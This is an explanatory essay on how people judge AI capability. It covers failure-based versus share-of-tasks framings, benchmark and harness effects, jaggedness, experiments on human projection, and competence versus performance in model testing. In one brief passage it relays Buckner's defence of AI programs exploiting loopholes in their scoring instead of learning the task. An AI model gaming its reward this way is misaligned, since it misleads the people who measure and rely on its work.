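# Judging AI capability: remaining failures, the share of tasks done, and the evidence from benchmarks, anecdotes and expert surveys

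## What does it mean to judge AI by its remaining failures?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software, answer graduate-level science questions and carry out errands on a computer, and people disagree sharply about how capable that makes them. Most of these systems run on large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. Developers then train the models further to converse, write code and operate other software.

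Much of the disagreement about AI capability comes from people judging it in two different ways. In the remaining-failure framing, they judge a system's capability, or its progress, by the tasks it still fails. In the share-of-tasks framing, they fix a set of tasks and ask what fraction the system does at least as well as humans. Two readers using different framings can form opposite impressions from the same test results.

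### One system, two scorecards

In an invented example, a company lists 1,000 office tasks and counts a success whenever an AI system's work is at least as good as a competent employee's. On the first test, the system succeeds on 600 tasks, or 60%. Two years later, an improved version succeeds on 950, or 95%. The number of failures has fallen by seven-eighths, from 400 to 50.

A critic who publishes a list of ten things the system can't do has 400 failures to choose from at the first date and 50 at the later one. The critic runs short only once the system passes 99%, since 99% of 1,000 tasks still leaves ten failures. Below that level, a reader can't tell from a full list whether the system completes 60% of the tasks or 95%.

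A list of successes can mislead just as much as a list of failures. An enthusiast can list ten successes for a system that succeeds on 1% of the tasks. Both lists lack a denominator, the number of attempts or tasks from which the reported cases came.

The items on a list of failures can still be informative. If the early list includes misread invoices and the later one contains only badly negotiated contracts, the company has learned something about which work it can hand over. The 95% figure also has a weakness, because somebody chose the thousand tasks and gave each the same weight. If the payroll run is among the 50 failures, the other 950 results will not reassure the company much.

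In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) take this last point much further. They argue that nobody has a non-arbitrary way to sort all possible goals and environments into types and weight them, so for any formula that gives an overall intelligence score, another that is about as plausible will give a very different score. This seems a sound objection to reading "95%" as an amount of intelligence. It is a weaker objection to comparing 600 with 950, because the tasks and weights are the same at both dates.

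### The kinds of evidence

To measure the share of tasks AI can do, researchers need a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. To measure the share it can do as well as people, they also need a human baseline, which is the measured score of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. A failure rate is hard to interpret without this baseline. For example, the summary of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of the field, says that AI agents (systems that take a series of steps on their own) still fail about one attempt in three on structured benchmarks. It also says that the best score on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on ordinary computer operating systems, is 66.3%, within 6 percentage points of human performance. The people in the baseline therefore failed more than a quarter of the tasks too. A reader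 who sees only the one-in-three figure will probably assume that people fail almost none.

A test result also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions and sets its number of attempts. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report of November 2026, describes results from ShellBench, a benchmark of everyday chores involving emails, calendars and receipts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a harness called Pi but lost to it in another called Claude Code. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. The researchers found that the choice of model generally mattered more than the choice of harness, but a failure on the benchmark still reflects both.

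Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), a paper on abilities that current tests miss, describes a model that repeatedly proposed invalid positions in a chess endgame exercise. The model could write excellent code and had already loaded chess software that would have checked the positions, yet it never changed its approach. A tester who told it to run the check might well have recorded a success. Whether the model should get credit for an ability it has but doesn't use unprompted depends on whether the eventual user will know to ask for it.

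Anecdotes, case studies and expert surveys provide evidence without a benchmark. An anecdote reports one episode, usually without the number of attempts that came before it. A case study follows one task or a few in detail and records the set-up and the outcome. In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, published several in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, based on a series of open-ended jobs he gave Claude Fable 5.2. One job was to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console, for which he knew of no public instructions. The model worked out how to control the keys and wrote six games on its first try. Such a study shows details that a score would leave out, though here one person picked the jobs and did most of the judging. An expert survey asks a defined group of specialists what systems can do or when they will do more. It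 collects opinions about capability, which may not match measurements of it.

### "Never be able to make one to do X"

People were judging machines by what they couldn't do before the field was called artificial intelligence. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed the imitation game in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. In the game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing also discussed the objections he expected, including a group he called arguments from various disabilities. The objector accepts everything machines have done so far but says that "you will never be able to make one to do X". Turing's examples of X included being kind, having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and doing something really new.

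Turing observed that people usually offered no support for these claims. He suspected that they were unconsciously generalising from the thousands of machines they had seen, nearly all built for one narrow purpose, and concluding that any machine must be narrow. He compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He also noticed that describing how a machine might do X rarely helped, because the listener would then find the method too lowly to count.

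That last remark anticipates what people now call the AI effect, the habit of no longer counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Its best-known statement is "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", which writers attribute to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. In his *CV*, Tesler dates the saying to about 1970 and says his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". While the popular version is a joke about a research field, Tesler's point was about how people see themselves. Many people define humanity partly by an intelligence they believe is unique to humans, so they must classify anything a machine or an animal can do as something else.

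In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck called it an odd paradox that successful AI programs are absorbed into other fields, while AI researchers keep the unsolved problems. Reading printed text and recognising speech were once central problems of AI and later became ordinary engineering. At the invented company, if the scorer strikes every solved task from the list as mere computation, the system can do 0% of the remaining tasks at the first test and still 0% two years later.

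Some of this goalpost-moving can reasonably be defended. Before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it was reasonable to think that champion-level chess required broad intelligence. Deep Blue won by searching enormous numbers of positions and could do nothing else, so people learned that chess was a poor test of breadth. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall. It was therefore fair to stop inferring general intelligence from skill at chess, though chess should still count among the things machines can do.

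### Why the profile is uneven

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform at adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, which seem simple because we do them without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning, in his view, is recent and feels hard because people are not very good at it.

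The pattern persists in household tasks, where Stanford HAI reports that robots succeed at only 12%. But it also reports that Waymo's driverless cars make about 450,000 trips a week across five American cities, and driving depends on perception and movement throughout. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox predicts anything, because he thinks it describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on. On this evidence, the paradox seems to describe many cases fairly well but isn't a safe way to forecast new ones.

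The more general term is jaggedness, meaning that a system does some tasks that are hard for people and fails at some that are easy for them. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment in which management consultants did better with AI on some realistic tasks and worse on others that looked similar. The paper's own economic model describes a system with high competence in some areas and high error in neighbouring ones. Such a system can be very good on average and still hard to use, because users can't tell in advance where it will fail.

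Jaggedness explains why critics can point to astonishing failures and enthusiasts to astonishing successes in the same set of results. Machines don't find tasks hard in the same order people do. If they did, a system that could do 95% of the company's 1,000 tasks would fail only the 50 that people find hardest, and nobody would think those failures strange. Instead, some of the 50 it fails are things a child can do, and some of the 950 it completes are things few adults can do.

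The astonishment comes from applying to AI a rule that works well for people. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026) that one skill often predicts similar skills in humans, but not in AI systems. Someone who can't add won't be able to do calculus, so failing at addition is enough to rule it out. The rule can also lead people to overestimate AI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which scores systems on ten areas of human cognition, uses the term "capability contortions" for cases where a strength hides a weakness, as when a system that can't retain what it learns seems to remember because it looks everything up again each time.

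Evolution can't fully explain the strengths and weaknesses of current systems, since many of the gaps are now within office work. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) sees rapid gains in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity, but modest effects in most other professions. He explains this with a concept from robotics called the sim-to-real gap. A robot can practise walking in a simulation and then walk in the real world, but for many other tasks, practice in simulation carries over badly. If he's right, a model's strengths depend heavily on which jobs developers can simulate well in training.

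Observers disagree about what kinds of failure remain in late 2026. Mollick thinks jaggedness is no longer about simple errors. He complains instead about taste and judgment, citing a research paper that ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and cut nothing, and a poetry course whose first version was accurate but joyless. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's newest model, which he says solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. But UA.News reports that in ShellBench tests the same month, agents failed in 79.5% of cases to take account of a child who needed picking up from school, which looks like a simple error. Perhaps simple errors survive mostly in cluttered, many-step settings like that one, which Mollick's set-piece challenges don't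 reproduce.

### Three questions that get mixed up

"How good is AI?" can mean at least three things: what a given system can do now, how fast systems are improving, or whether the system works as a human mind does. A failure may help answer one of these questions but provide almost no evidence about the others.

Clock reading has become a standard example of AI's remaining failures. Stanford HAI contrasts the gold-medal level that Google's Gemini Deep Think reached at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with results on ClockBench, a test with 180 analog clock designs. The best model on ClockBench in March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High, read the time correctly in 50.6% of cases, against 90.1% for people. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) mistakenly attributed both the medal and the failure at clocks to "the same top-tier model".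 Anecdotes often combine the best successes and worst failures of different systems in this way, as if they all belonged to one AI.

The clock score of 50.6% shows that nobody should have relied on these models to read a dial in March 2026, but one score can't establish how fast models are improving. An earlier study of seven older models found a best score of 22.6% on clock reading. It used different clock images, so the gap between the two scores isn't a reliable measure of progress. Measuring the pace of improvement requires giving the same test under comparable conditions at two dates.

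Clock reading shows most clearly how the models differ from people. When people misread a clock in the test, their median error was three minutes, while the models' was between one and three hours. Another study trained models on 5,000 artificial clock images, and they still failed in ways that a person who has learned to tell the time doesn't. They improved on familiar styles but failed on distorted dials and thinner hands, and a model that confused the hour hand with the minute hand also became worse at judging which way the hands pointed.

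In 1950, Turing wrote that he did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. He allowed that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly expect AI to be "strange intelligence", with superhuman feats alongside blunders few humans would make. They conclude that an obvious blunder does not by itself disprove great general ability, and that a superb score on one kind of test does not establish it. Mitchell concludes from such blunders that whatever models of the world these systems contain are not like ours. Her view is compatible with theirs, because she is mainly making a claim about how the systems work, while they are making one about how much the systems can do.

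The questions do overlap in one practical way. *Cognitive Dark Matter* argues that the trouble with jagged systems is how they fail as well as that they fail, because people's intuitions about how an ability carries over from task to task come from dealing with other people. A manager can usually guess where a tired or inexperienced employee will slip and check the work there. If a system's mistakes follow no familiar pattern, the manager may have to check all 1,000 tasks to find the 50 mistakes, and the time this takes limits how useful the system is to the company, whatever its share of successes.

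## Why do failures weigh so heavily in people's judgment?

A person who fails an easy task will usually fail harder ones too, but this rule works poorly for jagged AI systems. In *Human Learning about AI*, the economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) tested how far people apply it to AI anyway. They call the assumption that whatever is hard for people is also hard for a machine "human projection". The AI systems in their experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so the systems' scores are out of date, but the experiments studied the people judging them.

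### What people infer from an easy mistake

The inference has a standard mathematical form in item response theory, the statistics behind many school tests. Each test-taker has an ability *a* and each question a difficulty *d*, and the chance of a correct answer is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − d)))

The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and it rises as ability increases relative to difficulty. This formula is one common version of the more general "ability model" that Dreyfuss and Raux use. In that model, failing an easy task is the best evidence of low ability, and succeeding at a hard one is the best evidence of high ability.

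Suppose an employer thinks a new worker is equally likely to be strong (a = 1) or weak (a = −1), and then sees the result of a single task. Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a belief after new evidence, gives these figures:

| Task | Strong worker fails | Weak worker fails | Belief in "weak" after a failure | Belief in "strong" after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (d = −2) | 5% | 27% | 85% | 57% |
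| Hard (d = 2) | 73% | 95% | 57% | 85% |

Failing an easy task is strong evidence of low ability because capable workers rarely do it. We learn little from a failure on a hard task, since nearly everyone fails it.

Now suppose the worker is a machine, and every task is equally difficult for it (*d* = 0), however hard people find it. A strong machine fails 27% of the time and a weak one 73%, so after any failure the employer should put the probability that the machine is weak at 73%. An employer who goes by human difficulty will put it too high, at 85%, after a failure on a task people find easy, and too low, at 57%, after a failure on one they find hard. The error is even larger when a task is easy for people but hard for machines, as reading a clock has been. For the machine, *d* might be 2 on such a task, so the employer would put the probability at 85% when it should be 57%.

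Projection can be partial. Dreyfuss and Raux describe the difficulty people perceive as a weighted average of human difficulty and true machine difficulty. In the example where every task has d = 0 for the machine, equal weights still put the employer at 81% after a failure on an easy task.

The same habit that makes people write off a system for a silly mistake also makes them trust it too much after an impressive success. As the last column of the table shows, a success on a task that people find hard should raise belief in "strong" to 73% for this machine, but an employer who projects will raise it to 85%.

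### The school mathematics experiment

To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. They measured each problem's human difficulty by the share of adults in an online sample who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of the problems correctly, compared with 67% for the adults. Its performance did not correlate with human difficulty, and it missed about a fifth of the problems at every level, including the easiest.

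The researchers then asked 911 people to estimate ChatGPT's chance of solving particular problems, and another 222 to estimate the chance for a randomly chosen person. The average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, which was almost exactly right, but people misjudged how its success varied with difficulty. They expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, but its actual success rate hardly changed. The second group expected a random person's success rate to fall from 85% to 30%. So people assumed that problems that are harder for humans would also be harder for ChatGPT, though they expected it to do better than a person on the hard ones.

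Next, participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different problem, and revised their estimate. As the ability model predicts, they lowered their estimates more when it had failed an easy problem than a hard one, and raised them more when it had solved a hard problem than an easy one. But every extra 10 percentage points of human difficulty increased the rise after a success by about 1.6 points and reduced the fall after a failure by only about 0.8 points.

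How hard a task is for humans affected participants' interpretation of AI's successes about twice as strongly as their interpretation of its failures. This fits poorly with the popular story that people shrug off AI's impressive successes and seize on its silly mistakes. One explanation Dreyfuss and Raux consider is that people also compare tasks directly. Participants always had to make a prediction about a hard problem, so a failure on an easy one may have seemed less relevant.

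### All or nothing

Believing in a single level of ability also affects how people divide up work. If there are two kinds of task and AI beats people at one, an employer who projects will conclude that AI has more ability and so must beat people at the other too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, in their model, an employer who projects fully ends up giving AI all of the work or none of it, even when the best choice is to give AI one kind of task and people the other. An employer who gives AI nothing also stops seeing how it performs, so their pessimism can last indefinitely.

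In the experiment that tested this, participants made 60 decisions about whether a person or an AI should attempt a mathematics problem, and saw the result each time. People succeeded on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of both. Participants then chose who would attempt ten more problems of each type. Using people for the easy problems and AI for the hard ones was the best choice, with an expected 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Using AI for everything would give 13.2, and using people for everything 10.1. In this set-up, trusting the AI too much therefore lost at most 1.2 expected correct answers, while rejecting it completely lost 4.3.

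Some participants saw the AI presented as "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and typed out its sample answers on the screen, while others saw a plain "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% handed both kinds of problem to the AI, compared with 15% in the black-box group. Fewer people chose the best split with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%). Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that a human-like appearance encourages people to expect human-like strengths and weaknesses.

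These percentages come from only 59 and 58 people. An earlier sample of 309 also showed less over-adoption with the black box, but no increase in the share making the best choice. The researchers suspected that many of those participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people, so they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample. That seems a reasonable fix, but I have more confidence in the over-adoption finding because it appeared in both samples.

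### A wrong answer about car seats

The third study involved a real product, Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org that matches each question to answers checked by the site's staff. When Dewey goes wrong, it usually gives a good answer to a different question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install one, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could conceivably make the first mistake.

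Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real conversations like this, in which parents had rated both answers equally useless but one misunderstanding much more reasonable than the other. They showed 905 current or expecting parents three good answers followed by two bad ones, and varied only whether the bad ones were reasonable. Unreasonable mistakes lowered the parents' estimate of Dewey's accuracy 80% more than reasonable ones did, and their trust 75% more. At the end, 49% of those who had seen reasonable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones.

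This experiment is the best evidence that strange failures put people off, because it held the number and usefulness of the failures constant and recorded people's choices as well as their opinions. The evidence on later use is more limited. Within three weeks, about 15 people in one group (3.3%) and about 6 in the other (1.3%) had asked Dewey a question.

Most of Dewey's answers get high ratings, so the parents who turned away from it were probably giving up something useful. Yet Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection an error. Few users know how a chatbot works, so a sensible first guess is that it will do well where a person would. Someone who judged every kind of task separately would avoid the distortion but take longer to learn what the chatbot can do.

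### A contrary result

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected people to pay less for a tool that failed at easy tasks than for one that failed at hard tasks, but found no significant difference. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, ranging from a chain of three boxes to seven boxes with a fork. The tool got one, three or five of the diagrams wrong, either the simplest ones or the most complex.

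Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the chance at that price rather than at their bid. Participants therefore had reason to bid exactly what they thought the chance was worth.

The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents for people who had seen errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents for those who had seen them on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.161). Even the number of errors had a fairly modest effect. A bidder who didn't mind risk, and who expected the tool to do as well as it had in the demonstration, would have bid 45 cents after a 10% error rate and 25 cents after a 50% one. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so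 the low bids may partly reflect doubts about their own skill. Still, a few failures don't seem to have overwhelmed their judgment.

Several things could explain why this result differs from the parenting study:

- The sample was large enough to detect a difference of about 5 cents reliably, so a smaller penalty for easy errors could have gone unnoticed.
- Beliefs may shift without changing what people will pay. On a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be, easy errors did more damage than hard ones (p = 0.036).
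- The errors followed a pattern that was easy to spot. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept an unhuman tool if they know where it fails, as they do with calculators. A parent has no way to guess which question Dewey will misunderstand next.

The formula from earlier suggests another explanation for the null result, which Anthis and colleagues don't discuss. Both groups saw the same ten diagrams, so the people who saw the tool fail at easy ones also saw it succeed at hard ones. In the employer example, an easy failure raises belief in "weak" to 85%, but a hard success then brings it back to 50%. A hard failure and an easy success also leave it at 50%. Under this formula, only the number of successes matters when everyone sees the same set of tasks, so even someone who projected completely would have had no reason to bid differently in the two groups. If that's right, the null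 result is weak evidence against projection, and people may misjudge a tool mainly when they see a failure without the rest of its record.

Familiarity with AI may matter as well. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors bid significantly less than those who saw five hard ones. Participants who followed AI more regularly showed no such difference. This was an exploratory subgroup analysis, so it needs to be repeated. The result would make sense if people project less once they have heard that AI's abilities are uneven.

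### How far one result spreads

A failure also lowers people's opinion of an AI more if they take it as evidence about unrelated tasks. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues studied this in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), using the same kind of ability-minus-difficulty formula. In January 2023 they had 203 people answer sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or a language model.

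Failures may weigh heavily partly because people expect AI to make so few of them. Participants who got no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12 and another person to beat them by only 0.8, although the real human and AI partners were about equally accurate. Feedback narrowed the gap, but after 16 sets people still rated a high-scoring AI about 0.6 questions above an equally good person. Dreyfuss and Raux found similar optimism, with 43% of all estimates about ChatGPT at exactly 100%.

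People also expected the AI's scores to vary less across subjects than a person's, though the two varied about equally. When the AI turned out to be weaker than they had thought, they lowered their estimates in all four subjects, including mathematics and video games, where they had been underestimating it. They learned something about its strengths and weaknesses, but not enough.

People generalise only so far from a model's successes and failures. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of people seeing what a model got right or wrong and predicting where else it would succeed. The predictions were consistent enough for software to anticipate them. According to Dreyfuss and Raux, people in that study carried conclusions over from mathematics to physics but not from mathematics to literature.

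Vafa and colleagues also found that more capable models, such as GPT-4, could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, especially where mistakes mattered most. The models' successes and failures didn't follow the pattern people expected. Projection can lead people to trust a model too much, which is arguably more dangerous than trusting it too little, because people who refuse to use a chatbot for a risky job aren't harmed by its mistakes.

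### Do failures outweigh successes?

Projection explains why people give some failures more weight than others, but it doesn't by itself explain why they give failures more weight than successes, or a machine's failures more weight than a person's.

The classic evidence for a double standard concerns simpler algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people became less willing to use a forecasting algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even when they saw it beat a human forecaster. Anthis and colleagues summarise this work as showing that people punish a tool more harshly than a human adviser for minor mistakes.

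Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) later reported the reverse in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings can be reconciled, because aversion appeared after people had watched the algorithm err. People who expect a lot from an algorithm and lose trust sharply when it errs would show both patterns. Trust also depends on whether people see the task as objective and whether they can override the result. Dreyfuss and Raux add that projection can raise or lower trust, which may explain some of the conflict.

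*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) comes closer to measuring how much a failure weighs against the successes around it. In the first of three experiments, 33 people viewed sequences of ten images and rated what they believed was an AI system highlighting people near railway tracks. Müller had placed the highlights by hand. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating was 95.0 for flawless sequences, 66.2 when the system missed someone who was hard to see, and 53.9 when it missed someone in plain view. Ratings fell further after an obvious miss, as projection predicts, but most of the drop occurred even when the person was hard to see.

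Participants rated each image and then the whole sequence. When the system had missed someone, they rated the sequence lower than the average of their ratings of its ten images. The gap was about 8 points when the missed person was hard to see and 15 when the person was in plain view. A few bad images therefore affected the overall rating by more than their share, which is about the most direct evidence these studies offer for the popular claim.

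Part of that weight came from the stakes. The instructions said clearly that the system could not judge danger and that its only job was to detect people. Even so, when the missed people were hard to see, ratings averaged 36.3 if they were in the path of a nearby train and 81.9 if they were far away and clear of it. Strictly speaking, participants should not have counted the danger, but anyone deciding whether to let the train run would want to consider it.

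### Screenshots and professional identity

The experiments support the claims that people judge AI's mistakes by human standards and that a bizarre mistake can reduce trust more than an equally useless but understandable one. Two popular explanations that go beyond this evidence are plausible, but for now they are conjecture.

One possible explanation is that widely shared screenshots of silly failures have lowered the public's opinion of AI. There is some support for this, since a screenshot shows a failure on an easy task and leaves out the system's successes on hard ones. But people also share AI's triumphs, which can make it look better than it is by leaving out its failures. None of these studies measured what people see online or how it changes their views. A direct test would show one group a failure on its own and another group the same failure among the system's other results, then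 compare what the two groups expect of the system.

The second explanation is that professionals dwell on AI's failures because its successes threaten their standing. Logg and colleagues found that experienced forecasters relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and that this made them less accurate. That might be professional pride, but it might equally be habit or misplaced confidence in their own methods. Threatened status can't be the whole explanation, because the parents who turned away from Dewey after the baby-food answer were choosing where to get advice, and most of them presumably had no career at stake.

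## What does a single failure show about a system?

A failure can be evidence that an AI system lacks an ability, though people may overreact to it. The evidence is indirect because a system can have an ability and fail to show it on a particular occasion, just as someone who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Cognitive scientists call the underlying ability competence and the behaviour on a given occasion performance, a distinction the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965.

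### Making the comparison fair

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to AI. He observes that intelligent creatures often know more than they show, because something like a short memory or clumsy hands gets in the way. Machines face different obstacles from ours, so a machine may behave differently from a person without lacking the person's ability. Researchers should remove the obstacles, or give people and machines the same ones, before they conclude that the ability is missing.

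Psychologists who study infants and animals already check whether a failure reflects a missing ability or something else, and the evidence can point to either. Babies seem to drop their toys because of poor motor control, not because they know nothing about gravity. In puppet shows, they stare longer at an object floating in the air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests they expect unsupported things to fall. Chimpanzees might fail to learn speech only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is stronger evidence of a missing ability because signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract.

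Firestone gives three ways to make tests of machines fairer, each based on experiments with the image-recognition programs of the 2010s:

- **Give the machine human limits.** Changes too small for people to see could make a program call a cat a dog. When researchers passed the images through a model of the human retina first, the changes needed to fool the program became visible, and people who glimpsed the picture also saw a dog.
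- **Give people the machine's limits.** Programs labelled meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle", but they had to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who also had to choose from a list picked the program's label more often than chance would predict.
- **Fit the task to each side.** People recognise an object from a small patch of a picture until the patch shrinks past a critical size, then abruptly fail, while programs seemed to get worse gradually. But researchers had picked the patches to suit people. With patches picked to suit the program, it failed abruptly too.

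Firestone could find no obstacle that explained one of the failures. Nine image networks scored at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same or different. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million. Firestone therefore concluded that the difference between people and networks was probably deep, though he allowed that some other test might still show that the networks have the ability.

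Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, argues that critics also overestimate human ability, because they measure the machine's performance but judge people's by introspection and common sense. They then penalise the machine for faults that people share, or forget how much help people had. Buckner calls this bias "anthropofabulation", meaning a human-centred definition of an ability combined with an exaggerated view of how well humans perform.

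Buckner disputes the complaint that neural networks need far more examples than people do. Human vision takes in about 10 to 12 images a second, so a baby who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets at least 6,000 views of it, and the brain replays experiences during sleep. Common sense might count all this as one example, but Buckner thinks tens of thousands would be fairer. He also answers the charge that AI programs exploit loopholes in their scoring instead of learning the task. Players of the video game *Fallout 4* have spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues because each one earned a few experience points, and nobody concludes that they don't understand the game.

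These examples weaken the inference that a fault in a machine reveals a deep difference from people, but only a human baseline can show whether people and machines have the fault equally often. Buckner left language out of his argument, but *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises the same worry about grammar tests, where critics may demand near-perfect scores from a model and excuse people's errors as slips.

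### Other reasons for a failed trial

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) extend the argument to language models. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard under fair testing conditions. A student can pass a test without competence by cheating, or fail it despite being well prepared because of panic. Researchers who study people allow for both cases. With language models, Millière and Rathkopf argue, researchers distrust successes but tend to assume that a failure shows a lack of competence. Millière and Rathkopf call this assumption "auxiliary oversight", because it overlooks causes of failure unrelated to the ability being tested.

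Most of these causes have a fairly simple check:

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Misleading wording or too little guidance | Reword the task, and give the model the same examples and practice as the people |
| Input in an awkward format | Present the same information in another form |
| Output limits or a rigid answer format | Work out how long a full answer is, and accept other forms of answer |
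| Missing tools | Run the test with and without a calculator or the means to run code |
| Too little computation | Allow more working before the answer and see whether the score rises |
| Refusal | Read the responses and count refusals separately from wrong answers |
| Chance | Repeat the trial and report every attempt |
| Faulty test software | Rerun with full logs, and feed in an answer known to be right |

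The checks can reverse a result. In one study that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, people beat language models at sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with a test of whether a model can follow a story character's mistaken belief. A model that can't answer in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the right ending than to the wrong one.

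The amount of computation a model does can matter just as much. Millière and Rathkopf gave an experimental model a sentence about someone who made lamps from glow sticks in jars but needed larger jars because something was "too big". The model had to fill in what was too big. With the same sentence, the same model favoured "jars" after a few rounds of internal processing and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more rounds.

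Sometimes a failure is entirely the tester's fault. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a preprint on how models apply rules with exceptions, at first reported that GPT-5.4 scored 7 out of 11 when set to reason briefly. In a rerun with closer monitoring, the model scored 11 out of 11. The revised version withdraws the finding and names the test software as the most likely cause of the low score.

Chance is the easiest cause to quantify. If a system fails all *n* independent trials, the highest success rate that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time is:

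p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A single failed trial is compatible with a system that succeeds 95% of the time, which is the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate. With no successes, the limit falls to 26% after ten failures, 11% after 25 and 3% after 100. It applies only to the conditions of the test. If a question is badly worded, the wording could still be the cause after a hundred failures.

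Rerunning a test can't reveal every cause of a failure. Researchers examined the internal workings of small networks trained on a type of arithmetic and found that the networks had learned a general method but still gave wrong answers because memorised answers interfered with it. Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that such a competence is merely fragile, and reply that the working method exists and can be isolated. That is a good reply for a scientist studying the network, but a user still gets the wrong answer.

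### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

Several of these causes came up in a dispute that began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out many intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all since superseded. They used puzzles because they could adjust the puzzles' size and check every move with a simulator, and because they hoped to avoid contamination, the presence of test tasks or answers in the training data.

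There were four puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping:** swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers along a line by sliding and jumping, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
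- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The researchers ran 25 trials at each puzzle size. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and both kinds solved none of the large ones. As the puzzles neared the size where they failed completely, the reasoning models began to write less working, although they were well below their length limit. When given the solution method for Tower of Hanoi, the models still failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods might be meeting fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

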